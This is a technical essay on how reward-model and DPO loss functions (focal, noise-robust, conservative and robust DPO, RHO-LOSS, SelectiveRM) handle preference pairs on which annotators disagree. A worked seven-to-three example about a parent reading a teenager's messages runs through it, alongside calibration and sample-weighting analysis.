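The argument is convincing about where developers should collect judgments. It is weaker as a reason to increase the sample weight, because it assumes that all annotators draw the same line and that each case belongs on one side of it. When that is true and the line is just hard to see, more training near it should help. But the seven annotators who put parental responsibility first and the three who put privacy first draw different lines, and the request is contested because it falls between them. Extra weight on the majority label would only increase the model's confidence in the majority's answer.

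### Why a split pair never stops looking hard

If annotators split evenly on a pair of answers and training uses all their labels, the average cross-entropy for that pair can't fall below 0.69, which the model reaches by giving each answer 50%. A learnable pair may start at the same loss, but its loss falls as the model learns.

As the model learns the clear pairs, the contested ones take up a growing share of the loss. Imagine 900 clear pairs and 100 evenly split ones, with the model giving each answer a 50% probability when training starts. The split pairs account for 10% of the total loss. Once the model gives the right answer a 95% probability on the clear pairs, the split ones account for 60% of the cross-entropy, and for 99% of the focal loss with γ = 2. The opposing labels on the split pairs cancel out, so most of the remaining training effort is wasted. If the dataset has only one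 label for each pair, a flexible model can eventually memorise it, which lowers the loss but teaches the model one annotator's choice as if it were the right answer. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) also proved that, on uneven splits, the focal loss picks the majority label but leads to a predicted probability that differs from that label's actual share.

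GRPO would fail in a similar way. Suppose a randomly chosen annotator replaced the answer-checking program, and each answer had an even chance of approval regardless of its content. More than 99% of groups of eight answers would then contain both approvals and rejections. By Pikus and colleagues' measure, the problem would look almost perfectly learnable, however long training continued. Mixed results are a sign of something to learn only if the same answer always gets the same verdict.

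Mindermann and colleagues tested how hard-example selection performs when some labels can't be learned. At each step they drew a large batch of images and trained on the 10% with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this reached 90% accuracy, against 87% for random selection. After the researchers replaced 10% of the labels at random, high-loss selection fell to 28%, while random selection still reached 85%. High-loss selection had mostly picked images with corrupted labels. Even with clean labels, it did worse than random selection on two other image sets (42% against 54%, and 36% against 80%), partly because unusual images also have high losses.

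Random label errors aren't the same as disagreement, but the researchers also used 60,000 generated images of ambiguous handwritten digits. Selecting high-loss examples sped up training on ordinary digits but did badly on these. Although a digit that could be a 4 or a 9 involves no conflict of values, its loss behaves like the loss on a request that people firmly disagree about.

### Counting only the loss that training can reduce

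Mindermann and colleagues' remedy is to look for the examples that would most lower the loss on held-out data, meaning data kept out of training. Doing that directly would require a separate training step for every candidate. Using Bayes' rule, they show that the benefit of an example equals its current loss minus the loss it would have under a model that had also learned from the held-out data. They then approximate the second model with a small one trained on the held-out data alone:

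$$\text{reducible loss} = \underbrace{-\log p}_{\text{model in training}} - \underbrace{(-\log h)}_{\text{small helper model}}$$

Here p and h are the probabilities that the two models give to the recorded label. Suppose an addition problem and an evenly split pair both have a current loss of 0.69. The helper has learned addition and its loss on the problem is 0.05, so the reducible loss is 0.64. On the split pair the helper's loss is also 0.69, so the reducible loss is zero. An example that both models already get right also scores close to zero.

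This method, called RHO-LOSS, reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 both with and without the corrupted labels. On a million clothing photographs with error-prone labels from the web, it matched random selection's best accuracy in about one eighteenth of the steps. *No Train No Gain* (2023), a reassessment of efficient training methods for language models, notes that the method requires extra computation to train the helper, run it over the whole training set, and compute additional losses to choose each batch.

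For the seven-to-three pair about the phone, selecting by reducible loss also pushes the model towards the helper's prediction. Suppose the helper gives answer A a probability of 70% and the model in training gives it 50%. A label for A then has a reducible loss of 0.34 and a label for B has −0.51, so the method favours the majority's labels. If the model overshoots to 90%, the losses are −0.25 for A and 1.10 for B, and the method favours the dissenters' labels. Once the model and the helper agree, neither label has any reducible loss.

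That would work very well for a contested pair if the helper predicted the label share accurately. But reward models are poor at predicting disagreement on new pairs. If the helper gave A 95%, the dissenting labels would look like noise until the model became just as overconfident. Mindermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favour rare groups, because models learn the majority's examples sooner, or neglect them, because they contribute little to the held-out loss. They suggest that training the helper on unbiased data might reduce these problems.

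### Choosing what to ask annotators

A similar problem arises before training, when developers decide which examples to label. In active learning, a model trained on a few labels helps choose which items annotators label next. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, picks the items with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible labels. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that this relies on each item having one true label, which the annotator supplies without error. Where people validly differ, a high-entropy prediction may be correct, and the method would keep requesting labels for items that the model already predicts correctly.

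One fix, which Gruber and colleagues take from Baumler and colleagues (2023), is to train a second model to predict how much annotators will disagree, then request labels for the items where its prediction differs most from the main model's entropy. If the main model gives each answer 50% and the second model predicts an even split, there is little reason to request more labels. If the main model gives one answer 99% on a pair that should divide people, more labels are worth requesting, although uncertainty sampling would skip that pair. Like the reducible loss, this method subtracts the disagreement that would remain anyway. However, entropy is the same for a 70–30 split as for a 30–70 one, so a model that had the majority backwards would appear to need no more labels.

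Gruber and colleagues also recommend collecting several labels for the same item and choosing which people to ask, for instance to include a minority view. Their framework still needs testing, but the case for repeated labels is partly simple statistics. If 70% of a large population would prefer the answer that helps the parent, the share in a random sample of ten people will typically be off by about 14 percentage points, and in a sample of a hundred by about 5. Giving a single label more weight does not improve the estimate.

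## Why give contested labels less weight?

Mindermann and colleagues found that the examples with the highest loss often have wrong labels. Researchers who study learning from noisy labels look for ways to keep models from fitting those labels.

Large neural networks fit wrong labels easily. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks to fit a whole training set of random labels, as Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) recount in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*. Random labels have no pattern, so the networks must have memorised each one.

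Networks usually memorise wrong labels late in training. What a network learns from one correctly labelled dog helps it with the next, but it has to learn a dog labelled "lorry" separately. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that many remedies therefore rely on models fitting clean patterns before they memorise noise. Partway through training, the wrong labels tend to be the ones that still have a high loss.

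### Losses that random errors don't shift

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for loss functions whose best solution stays the same when some labels are wrong. They proved that a symmetric loss has this property. A loss is symmetric if the losses for all the possible labels add up to the same constant, C, whatever the model predicts. A preference pair has two possible labels, so the loss for the wrong label is C minus the loss for the right one, L. If a random fraction η of the labels is flipped, the expected loss is

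$$(1-\eta)L + \eta(C-L) = \eta C + (1-2\eta)L$$

The term ηC doesn't depend on the prediction, and 1 − 2η is positive when fewer than half the labels are wrong. The same prediction therefore minimises the loss with or without the wrong labels.

Mean absolute error is symmetric. Its loss on a pair is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. If the other label had been recorded, the loss would be p, so the two losses always add up to 1. Cross-entropy isn't symmetric, because its losses for the two labels add up to 1.39 if the model gives each answer 50% and to 4.62 if it gives one of them 99%.

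This robustness makes training slow. Under mean absolute error, a label pushes on the reward gap with a force of p(1 − p), which is tiny when p is close to zero. The model barely reacts to a label it finds very surprising, even if the label is correct and the model has yet to learn why. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Mean absolute error reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. Their generalized cross-entropy is a compromise between the two:

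$$\mathcal{L}_q = \frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

It approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and equals 1 − p when q is 1. Its slope is that of cross-entropy multiplied by p^q, which gives these forces on the reward gap:

| Probability given to the label | Cross-entropy | Generalized, q = 0.7 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
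| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Unlike the focal loss, which gives less weight to labels the model already assigns high probability, these losses give less weight to labels it assigns low probability. Once a reward model has learned to favour the answer that helps the parent read a sixteen-year-old's messages, they give less weight to the labels from the three annotators who preferred the refusal.

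Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a truncated version, which gives no weight to a label if the model's probability for it is below a threshold, which they set at 50%. With only two possible labels, that would remove all three dissenting labels as soon as the model gave the majority label a probability above 50%.

### Finding the suspect labels

Other methods try to identify the wrong labels and leave them out. Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks side by side. In each batch, each network picks the examples with the smallest loss, and the other network trains on them. The share left out starts at zero, because early losses reveal little about which labels are wrong, and grows to match the estimated share of wrong labels. A single network choosing its own training examples would reinforce its own mistakes, but two networks with different random starting points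 make somewhat different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the other's.

Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues set out in 2021 and built into the software Cleanlab, checks a dataset for label errors before the final training. A model predicts the label of each example after training on other parts of the data. The threshold for each label is the average probability the model gives that label on the examples that have it. If answers labelled "good" get an average probability of 80% for "good", the threshold is 80%, and an answer labelled "bad" that gets 85% for "good" is probably mislabelled.

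The thresholds adapt to the model's confidence, so the method works poorly when labels are hard to predict. If the model can do no better than guess, its probabilities and the thresholds stay close to 50%. The method then flags a label even when the model only slightly favors a different one, and it flags about half the dataset even if every annotator judged carefully.

### Correcting for flipped preferences

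Developers have adapted these ideas to preference pairs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label has the same probability ε of being the reverse of the true preference. They compare two ways of allowing for this. Conservative DPO, a method that Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the DPO loss for the recorded label with the loss for its opposite:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{chosen over rejected}) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{rejected over chosen})$$

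This is label smoothing, an older technique for reducing overconfidence. With ε = 0.1, the training target for a recorded win is 0.9 instead of 1. The same smoothing applies to every pair, whether it concerns arithmetic or a teenager's privacy.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that the average of this loss over random flips differs from the DPO loss on the true labels. Their own method, robust DPO, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

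$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{chosen over rejected}) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(\text{rejected over chosen})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the model gives the truly better answer a 90% chance of being preferred. The ordinary DPO loss on a correct label is 0.105. The robust loss is −0.169 if the recorded label is correct and 2.577 if it is flipped. Nine correct labels and one flipped label give an average robust loss of 0.105, the same as the ordinary loss when every label is correct.

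The two methods make opposite changes to each recorded label's weight, which is how strongly the label moves the model. At ε = 0.1, conservative DPO subtracts 0.1 from the weight and robust DPO adds 0.125. The extra weight makes a flipped label more harmful, but correct labels outnumber flipped ones, so on average it moves the model in the right direction.

To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used a sentiment classifier to label the better continuation in each pair, dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, and then flipped 40% of the labels at random. DPO scored 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with flipped ones. With the flipped labels, conservative DPO scored 0.83 and robust DPO scored 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model on the flipped labels and used it for reinforcement learning,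 the ordinary method scored 0.78, the conservative version 0.87 and the robust version 0.94.

In that experiment the errors had exactly the form the method assumes, because the researchers had created them that way. The flip rate in real preference data is unknown, so they suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, which means trying several values and checking each on held-out data. They trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, with ε set to 0.1. Robust DPO improved the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51% over its starting point, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. By their bounds, the correction also requires about 1.6 times as much data at a flip rate of 10%, and 25 times as much at 40%.

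Newer methods evaluate labels one at a time. *RE-PO* estimates the probability that each label is correct. *PLC-DPO* (2026) uses the model's margins between the two answers to sort pairs into clean, flipped and tied. A pair on which two groups firmly disagree fits none of these categories, because calling it clean or flipped would treat one group's judgment as an error, and calling it tied would mean that neither group had much of a preference.

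### When half a dataset looks like noise

Pan and colleagues developed a filter for reward models based on optimal transport, the mathematics of matching two collections at the lowest total cost. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labelled answers to the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching the label on answer i to the prediction for answer j is

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

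Here z is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, r is the recorded label and r̂ is the model's prediction. A match is close if the two texts are similar and the prediction agrees with the label. Ordinary optimal transport matches every label, whereas SelectiveRM matches only a set share and leaves the labels with the least close matches out of that training step. SelectiveRM is therefore likely to leave out a label that contradicts the model's predictions for similar answers.

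The researchers turned the ratings in three datasets into good-or-bad labels, flipped some of them, and trained small reward models on the result. SelectiveRM had a lower squared error on the unflipped test labels than any of the 15 other remedies they tried. On the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, its error was 0.057, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training and 0.082 for co-teaching.

To decide how many labels to leave out, Pan and colleagues estimate the share of noise with Cleanlab. They report these estimates for five public datasets:

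| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Under the same rule, SelectiveRM would leave out almost half the labels in SHP, a dataset of preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments.

These figures are poor evidence that so many labels are wrong. The two datasets with high estimates record which of two answers people preferred, but SelectiveRM scores answers one at a time. The estimates probably come from single answers too, since the 321,600 samples listed for HH-RLHF are about twice its number of training pairs. An answer's label would then depend on the answer it was compared with, so a good answer that lost to a better one would count as bad. Such labels are hard to predict from the answer alone, and Cleanlab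 flags close to half the data when it can't predict the labels.

A low estimate of label errors also doesn't mean that annotators agreed. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, but Zhang and colleagues found that annotators diverged on 24% of the pairs in its successor, HelpSteer2.

Pan and colleagues ran their experiments on the three datasets with low estimates because they could treat those labels as correct. The results are good evidence that SelectiveRM can handle labels that researchers have deliberately flipped, but they don't show what it would discard from HH-RLHF or SHP.

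### What developers leave out

Some developers remove disputed pairs without any special loss function, as NVIDIA did for the original release of HelpSteer2. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe their choices in more detail in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They started from 40 million public preference pairs, nearly all with AI-written text. For the part that people helped to label, language models first noted each pair's type of task, whether the preference was objective, how controversial it was, and what a user would want from a good answer, then wrote a guideline for choosing between those two answers.

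Annotators prioritized pairs marked as objective and uncontroversial, and discarded a pair if they couldn't tell which answer was better. Many pairs were uninformative. In some, both answers were requests for the user to clarify a vague question and differed only in wording. The language models rated 74% of pairs as low in controversy, 20% as medium and 6% as high.

The descriptions helped raise a reward model's average benchmark score, which went from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also saw the description, and to 74.2 when they could use search engines and AI tools as well. But a guideline can settle a question of values before anyone judges the pair. If the guideline for the parent's request put the child's privacy first, all ten annotators might choose the refusal, although seven would still prefer the other answer. Liu and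 colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not fully capture minority preferences.

They checked the original labels of the remaining pairs against reward models and AI judges, and kept 26 million of the 40 million pairs. Reversing labels in the discarded data and adding those pairs back raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. By their analysis, 92% of the reversed labels agreed with human judgment, so most of those labels had probably been wrong before. On a contested pair, though, reversing a label is worse than dropping it. If the filter reversed the three dissenting labels in the phone example, a seven-to-three split would become unanimous.

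That loss wouldn't show up in the benchmark scores. The researchers looked through several of the test sets and found that one answer in each pair was usually clearly better. A reward model can do very well on such pairs and still misrepresent how people feel about contested ones.

### What the guarantees assume

Ghosh and colleagues prove that training on noisy labels can give as accurate a classifier as training on clean ones. Their proof assumes that every example has a clean label. Pan and colleagues likewise define noise as any departure from a "true preference" and list subjective bias among its causes. But a value conflict, such as the one over the parent's request, has no clean label to recover. A developer could treat the majority's labels as clean, but that would be a decision about whose values count, which the theorem does not support.

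Chowdhury and colleagues assume a little less in Robust DPO, where people's choices vary randomly around one hidden reward function, so the true share of labels favoring a response can lie between 0 and 1. A pair's labels aren't enough to tell this variation from error. If the observed share is 0.7, the true share could be 0.75 with 10% of labels flipped, or 1 with 30% flipped. The developer chooses between these explanations by setting ε, the assumed flip rate.

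The wrong labels must also be in the minority. At an even split, the factor 1 − 2η in Ghosh and colleagues' proof is zero, and the robust DPO formula divides by zero. The assumption is reasonable for mistakes, because people who pay attention usually get a sum right. But when annotators disagree about values, which side is in the minority depends on whom the company hired. If annotators in another country preferred the refusal by six to four, the same method would treat the labels favoring the other response as errors.

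Finally, the simplest versions assume that errors are equally likely on all examples. Chowdhury and colleagues use one flip rate for every pair, and Zhang and Sabuncu assume that errors are equally likely on all inputs with the same true label. Ghosh and colleagues also allow the error rate to vary between examples, but their full guarantee then holds only if the model could reach zero loss on the clean labels. SelectiveRM also lets the rate depend on the text. None of these four methods accounts for who gave the label.

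Value conflicts depend on both the annotator and the question. A careless annotator will make mistakes about arithmetic and privacy alike, and many of these mistakes cancel out over a large dataset. Three annotators who put privacy first would agree with everyone else about arithmetic but differ from them in the same way whenever privacy comes up, a consistent pattern that a model could learn. A method that rated annotators by how often they agreed with the others would mark these three as unreliable, even if they were more consistent than anyone else.

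These assumptions fit some contested pairs, such as those where an annotator overlooked a mistake in an answer. But Zhang and colleagues traced only a minority of disagreements to such oversights, and most of the others involve no error to correct.

### Contradictory labels can teach the wrong lesson

Another argument for giving contested pairs less weight doesn't depend on there being a true label. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach reward models spurious cues, such as the format of the text. They give no figures and call the finding under-studied, but it has a plausible explanation. If annotators split evenly between helping and refusing on a thousand requests from parents who want to monitor their teenagers, whether an answer helps doesn't predict which answer they preferred. If the preferred answer happened to contain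 a bulleted list 55% of the time, lists are the only remaining feature the reward model can use to lower its loss, so it learns to reward them.

Giving those pairs less weight would weaken the lesson about lists. But the model would then answer such parents using whatever it had learned from other pairs, which could easily include lessons about formatting too. Liu and colleagues report a different remedy from the same experiments, which was to record the basis for each preference before using the pair. If seven labels came with the note that a parent's responsibility comes first, and three with the note that the child's privacy does, they would no longer contradict each other. The reward model could then learn from the content of the answers under either priority, without discounting anyone's label.

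## What does each method make of a judgment on which people split seven to three?

A loss function sets a training target for the pair about the sixteen-year-old's phone, whether or not its designers had contested pairs in mind. Suppose the training data contain all ten labels, seven for answer A (which explains how to read the messages) and three for answer B (which declines). Assume also that the model can fit the pair perfectly. The target is then the probability p for answer A at which the upward push from the seven labels cancels the downward push from the three, and training settles there.

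Under cross-entropy, each label for A widens the reward gap with a force of 1 − p, and each label for B narrows it with a force of p. Most of the other losses multiply these forces by a factor w, which depends on the probability the model gives to the recorded label. The pushes balance when

$$0.7\, w(p)\,(1-p) = 0.3\, w(1-p)\,p$$

Cross-entropy has no extra factor, so w is 1 on both sides and p is 0.7. *DPO Unchained* (2025) notes that DPO's loss is strictly proper, which means that only predicting the true share minimizes the expected loss.

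### Deriving the other targets

For generalized cross-entropy, the noise-robust loss from Zhang and Sabuncu, the factor is w(p) = p^q. Putting this into the balance and collecting the terms in p gives

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1-q} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{reward gap} = \frac{\log(0.7/0.3)}{1-q}$$

The numerator is 0.85, the gap under cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, the gap is 0.85/0.3, or 2.82, and the target is 0.94.

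Mean absolute error is the case q = 1, where the formula divides by zero. The average loss is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls in a straight line to its minimum at p = 1. Every label pushes with the same force, p(1 − p), so seven labels outweigh three at any value of p. Training therefore aims for p = 1, as it would after a majority vote.

The focal loss has a more complicated factor, because its multiplier (1 − p)^γ also changes as p changes. Ou and Zhang (2023), in *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, give the force of a single label as

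$$(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\bigl(1-p-\gamma\, p\log p\bigr)$$

where p is the probability of the recorded label. There is no neat solution for γ = 2, but a numerical search finds the balance just below 0.58. There, each of the seven labels pushes with a force of 0.187 and each of the three with a force of 0.437, so both sides add up to 1.31.

The two corrections to DPO need a different calculation, because they mix the loss for the recorded label with the loss for its opposite. In robust DPO, with an assumed error rate of ε, averaging over all ten labels gives an ordinary cross-entropy loss with a new label share:

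$$\frac{0.7(1-\varepsilon)-0.3\,\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{0.7-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Robust DPO's target is 0.75 if ε, the assumed rate of flipped labels, is 0.1, and exactly 1 if ε is 0.3. Conservative DPO adds the loss for the reversed label instead of subtracting it, so its target is 0.7(1 − ε) + 0.3ε, or 0.66 if ε is 0.1.

| Loss | Target for answer A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
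| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Cross-entropy, including ordinary DPO | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.94 | 2.82 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.00 | No limit |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.3 | 1.00 | No limit |

These differences appear only if the dataset includes the dissenting labels. If the developers record only the majority's choice, the focal loss, cross-entropy, generalized cross-entropy and mean absolute error all train the model toward a probability of 1 for that choice. If each pair has one label, the result depends on how the model learns from it. A model that memorises each label moves toward a probability of 1 for that label, while one that treats many similar requests alike effectively pools their labels, and the table then applies to the pooled share.

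### Towards a tie or towards the majority

The focal loss and the noise-robust losses err in opposite directions because the focal loss discounts the majority's labels, which are easy to predict, while the noise-robust losses discount the dissenters' labels, which are hard. Suppose the model's prediction p matches the true share of 0.7. Under the focal loss, the three dissenting labels together push about four times as hard as the seven majority labels, so the prediction falls towards an even split. Under generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7, the seven majority labels together push 1.8 times as hard as the three dissenting ones, so the prediction rises.

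Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the focal loss is strictly proper only when γ is 0, which makes it the same as cross-entropy. For any larger γ, the prediction that minimizes the loss on a two-way choice is too close to 50%, unless the labels are evenly split or unanimous. Even when 95% of annotators prefer one answer, that prediction is only 75% at γ = 2.

*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) shows that on two-way choices the focal loss acts almost exactly like a proper loss with the gap divided by about 0.95γ + 0.85. At γ = 2 the divisor is 2.75, close to the table's ratio of 0.85 to 0.32. Generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7 instead multiplies the gap by 3.3.

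Both distortions are therefore reversible in principle. Charoenphakdee and colleagues give an exact formula for recovering the true share from the focal loss's best prediction, and for generalized cross-entropy one can multiply the gap by 1 − q. Mean absolute error can't be corrected this way, because splits of 51 to 49 and 99 to 1 have the same target. In practice, generalized cross-entropy also loses much of the difference between splits. At q = 0.7, its targets for shares of 0.9 and 0.95 are both above 0.999, and a trained model is unlikely to match them precisely enough for anyone to tell them apart.

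The InternLM2 version of the focal loss behaves differently, because it discounts a label only when the model already agrees with it. At γ = 2, its average loss on the phone pair happens to be lowest at a prediction of 0.70. Although the loss keeps full weight on a tied pair, as its design suggests, its lowest points on an evenly split pair are at about 0.61 and 0.39, so training would push the model to favour one answer when the annotators favour neither.

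Robust DPO stretches the label share away from one half, and conservative DPO shrinks it towards one half by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. The stretched share can exceed 1. If ε is 0.4, it is 1.5 for the phone pair. No probability can match that, so the loss keeps falling without limit as the gap widens. The same thing happens whenever the dissenters' share is smaller than ε. With ε = 0.1, that includes a pair with a 95% majority and every single-label pair that the model can memorise. On those single-label pairs, training pushes the gap wider with a force of at least 0.125, however wide it already is. Because Chowdhury and colleagues use one ε for a whole dataset, their correction will overshoot on some real disagreements and undershoot on others.

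The exact share of people who prefer each answer doesn't always matter. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply symmetric losses, the family that includes mean absolute error, to preference pairs. They prove that the learned rewards rank answers in the same order as the true rewards, and that this is enough for the trained language model to earn a higher average true reward than it did before this training.

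The proof assumes that the better answer is the one most people would prefer if nobody made mistakes. That makes answer A better by definition on the phone pair, so a reward model that predicts A with certainty ranks the pair correctly. The theorem helps a developer who wants to find the majority's choice despite careless labels. It doesn't guarantee that the model preserves the information that three people in ten disagreed, because any positive gap between the two answers' scores satisfies it.

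### How a distorted target can improve calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Researchers have repeatedly found that a loss with the wrong target can improve calibration, which seems odd. Komisarenko and Kull explain it by the difference between training data and new data. A network trained with cross-entropy is usually well calibrated on its training examples and overconfident on new ones. The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides all the model's scores by a constant called the temperature, and a temperature above 1 makes the model less confident.

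According to Komisarenko and Kull, networks trained with cross-entropy typically need a temperature of about 2 to 2.5. The focal loss shrinks the scores during training by roughly as much as the network's overconfidence inflates them on new data, so the two errors can cancel. Their tests on the CIFAR-10 photographs fit this explanation. The best temperature was 1.72 after training with cross-entropy, 1.13 after the focal loss with γ = 1, 0.77 with γ = 3 and 0.44 with γ = 7. With γ = 3 and γ = 7, the networks had become underconfident and their scores needed sharpening.

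Any improvement therefore depends on how overconfident the network would otherwise have been. Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the best γ for the focal loss was 0 for a small network, 1 for a larger one and 2 for the largest. With only a tenth of the data, the best value for the largest network rose to 3. On most of 30 other datasets, the focal loss gave worse calibration than cross-entropy.

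Many reward models train on one label per pair, which pulls a flexible model towards certainty, and Zhang and colleagues found that they score sharply split pairs almost as decisively as agreed ones. A focal loss could plausibly help by bringing their average confidence down to a reasonable level. But dividing every gap between scores by about the same number leaves the pairs in the same order of confidence, so the contested ones would be no easier to find. A developer can get the same general reduction more predictably by training with cross-entropy and choosing a temperature afterwards.

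### Several robust losses emphasise medium difficulty

It is tempting to think of the focal loss as giving contested pairs more weight and of robust losses as giving them less. Ou and Zhang's analysis makes that description hard to keep. They show that many losses push the scores in the same direction and differ only in how strongly each example pushes. On a preference pair, the direction is simply towards a wider or narrower reward gap. The strength depends on how well the model already predicts the recorded label:

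| Loss | Strength of one label's push | Strongest when the model gives the label |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 − p | Close to 0% |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | (1 − p)²(1 − p − 2p log p) | About 6% |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | p^0.7 (1 − p) | About 41% |
| Mean absolute error | p(1 − p) | 50% |

The last two are bell-shaped. They give little weight to labels the model has already learned or to which it assigns very low probability, so most of the weight goes to examples of moderate difficulty. Ou and Zhang describe this as combining the easy-first and hard-first strategies.

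For the phone pair, mean absolute error therefore takes the disagreement into account at the start of training. An untrained reward model gives each answer a probability of about 50%, where each label has its maximum weight. As the model learns to prefer A, both sides' labels lose weight equally, and the majority wins only because it has more labels. Under generalized cross-entropy, the majority's labels lose weight faster than the dissenters' once p passes one half, and the two sides balance at 0.94, so the model doesn't reach certainty.

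Experiments with image labels show how this helps when the unusual labels are wrong. Ou and Zhang trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled 40% of the photographs. Under cross-entropy, correctly labelled examples had on average about half the weight of mislabelled ones, and accuracy was 28.5 percentage points lower than with clean labels. Under mean absolute error, the correct examples had 1.3 times the weight of the wrong ones, and accuracy was 10.4 points lower. In related experiments with random errors, networks trained with robust losses gradually gave the wrong labels lower probabilities. Correct labels reinforce one another, so learning from them lowers the probability of the wrong ones.

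Dissenting labels on a value conflict would probably be harder to unlearn than random errors because, like the majority's labels, they reinforce one another across similar requests. But when the model can't distinguish the two camps, the larger one still determines which way training moves the model.

The same analysis explains why mean absolute error trains so slowly on some tasks. With 100 possible labels, an untrained network gives the right one a probability of around 1%, where the bell-shaped weighting function is close to zero. Ou and Zhang stretched the function so that examples got substantial weight from the start of training, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 with clean labels rose from 3.7% to 71.0%, about the same as with cross-entropy. This problem should be much smaller for reward models, because a preference pair has only two labels and so starts near 50%, where the weight is highest.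 A pair that the model confidently misranks would still be slow to change.

The weights also keep changing as training continues. Once a model has learned the correct labels well, they have almost no weight left, and the wrong ones can dominate the remaining updates. On handwritten digits, Ou and Zhang found that a network trained with mean absolute error overfitted the wrong labels when training ran long enough at a constant learning rate. The theorem about the loss's best solution still held, but the network had lowered the loss another way, by memorising individual labels.

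### Fixed weights matter when pairs compete

The methods so far change weights according to the model's own predictions. A developer can instead choose weights in advance, for example by tripling the weight of every pair on which annotators disagree. This doesn't change the target for the phone pair, which stays at 0.7 under cross-entropy and 0.58 under the focal loss. It makes a lasting difference only when the model can't meet all its targets at once.

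Suppose one pair asks about controls on a six-year-old's tablet, and 95% of annotators prefer the answer that helps. Another asks about a seventeen-year-old's phone, and they split evenly. A model that hasn't learned to take the child's age into account gives both pairs the same probability, so a single parameter has to serve for both. Under cross-entropy, the best shared prediction is the weighted average of the two label shares:

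$$p = \frac{0.95 + 0.5\,w}{1+w}$$

Equal weights give 0.725. Tripling w, the weight on the contested pair, gives 0.61, so the model treats a nearly unanimous judgment about a small child as a close call. Cutting w to a third gives 0.84, so the model treats an even split about a teenager as a large majority. Changing the weight only moves the error from one pair to the other. The model could fit both pairs if it learned that age matters, and extra data about children of different ages or a larger model might make that possible.

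Changing the weight on one pair can also change the predictions for other pairs that share an answer with it. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities, and with equal weights the Bradley-Terry model predicts 50% for every comparison. Tripling the weight on the comparison between A and B raises the prediction for A over B to about 60%. The predictions for the other two majorities fall to about 45%, so the model ranks both of those pairs against the majority. Every annotator in this example is consistent, and the developer's choice of weights determines whose rankings the scores resemble most.

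Developers can give some comparisons more weight without noticing, because a comparison that appears three times as often in the data has the same average effect as one with triple weight. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of answers to compare affects the trained model. For some training objectives, the best solution generally depends on how often each comparison appears, unless people's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

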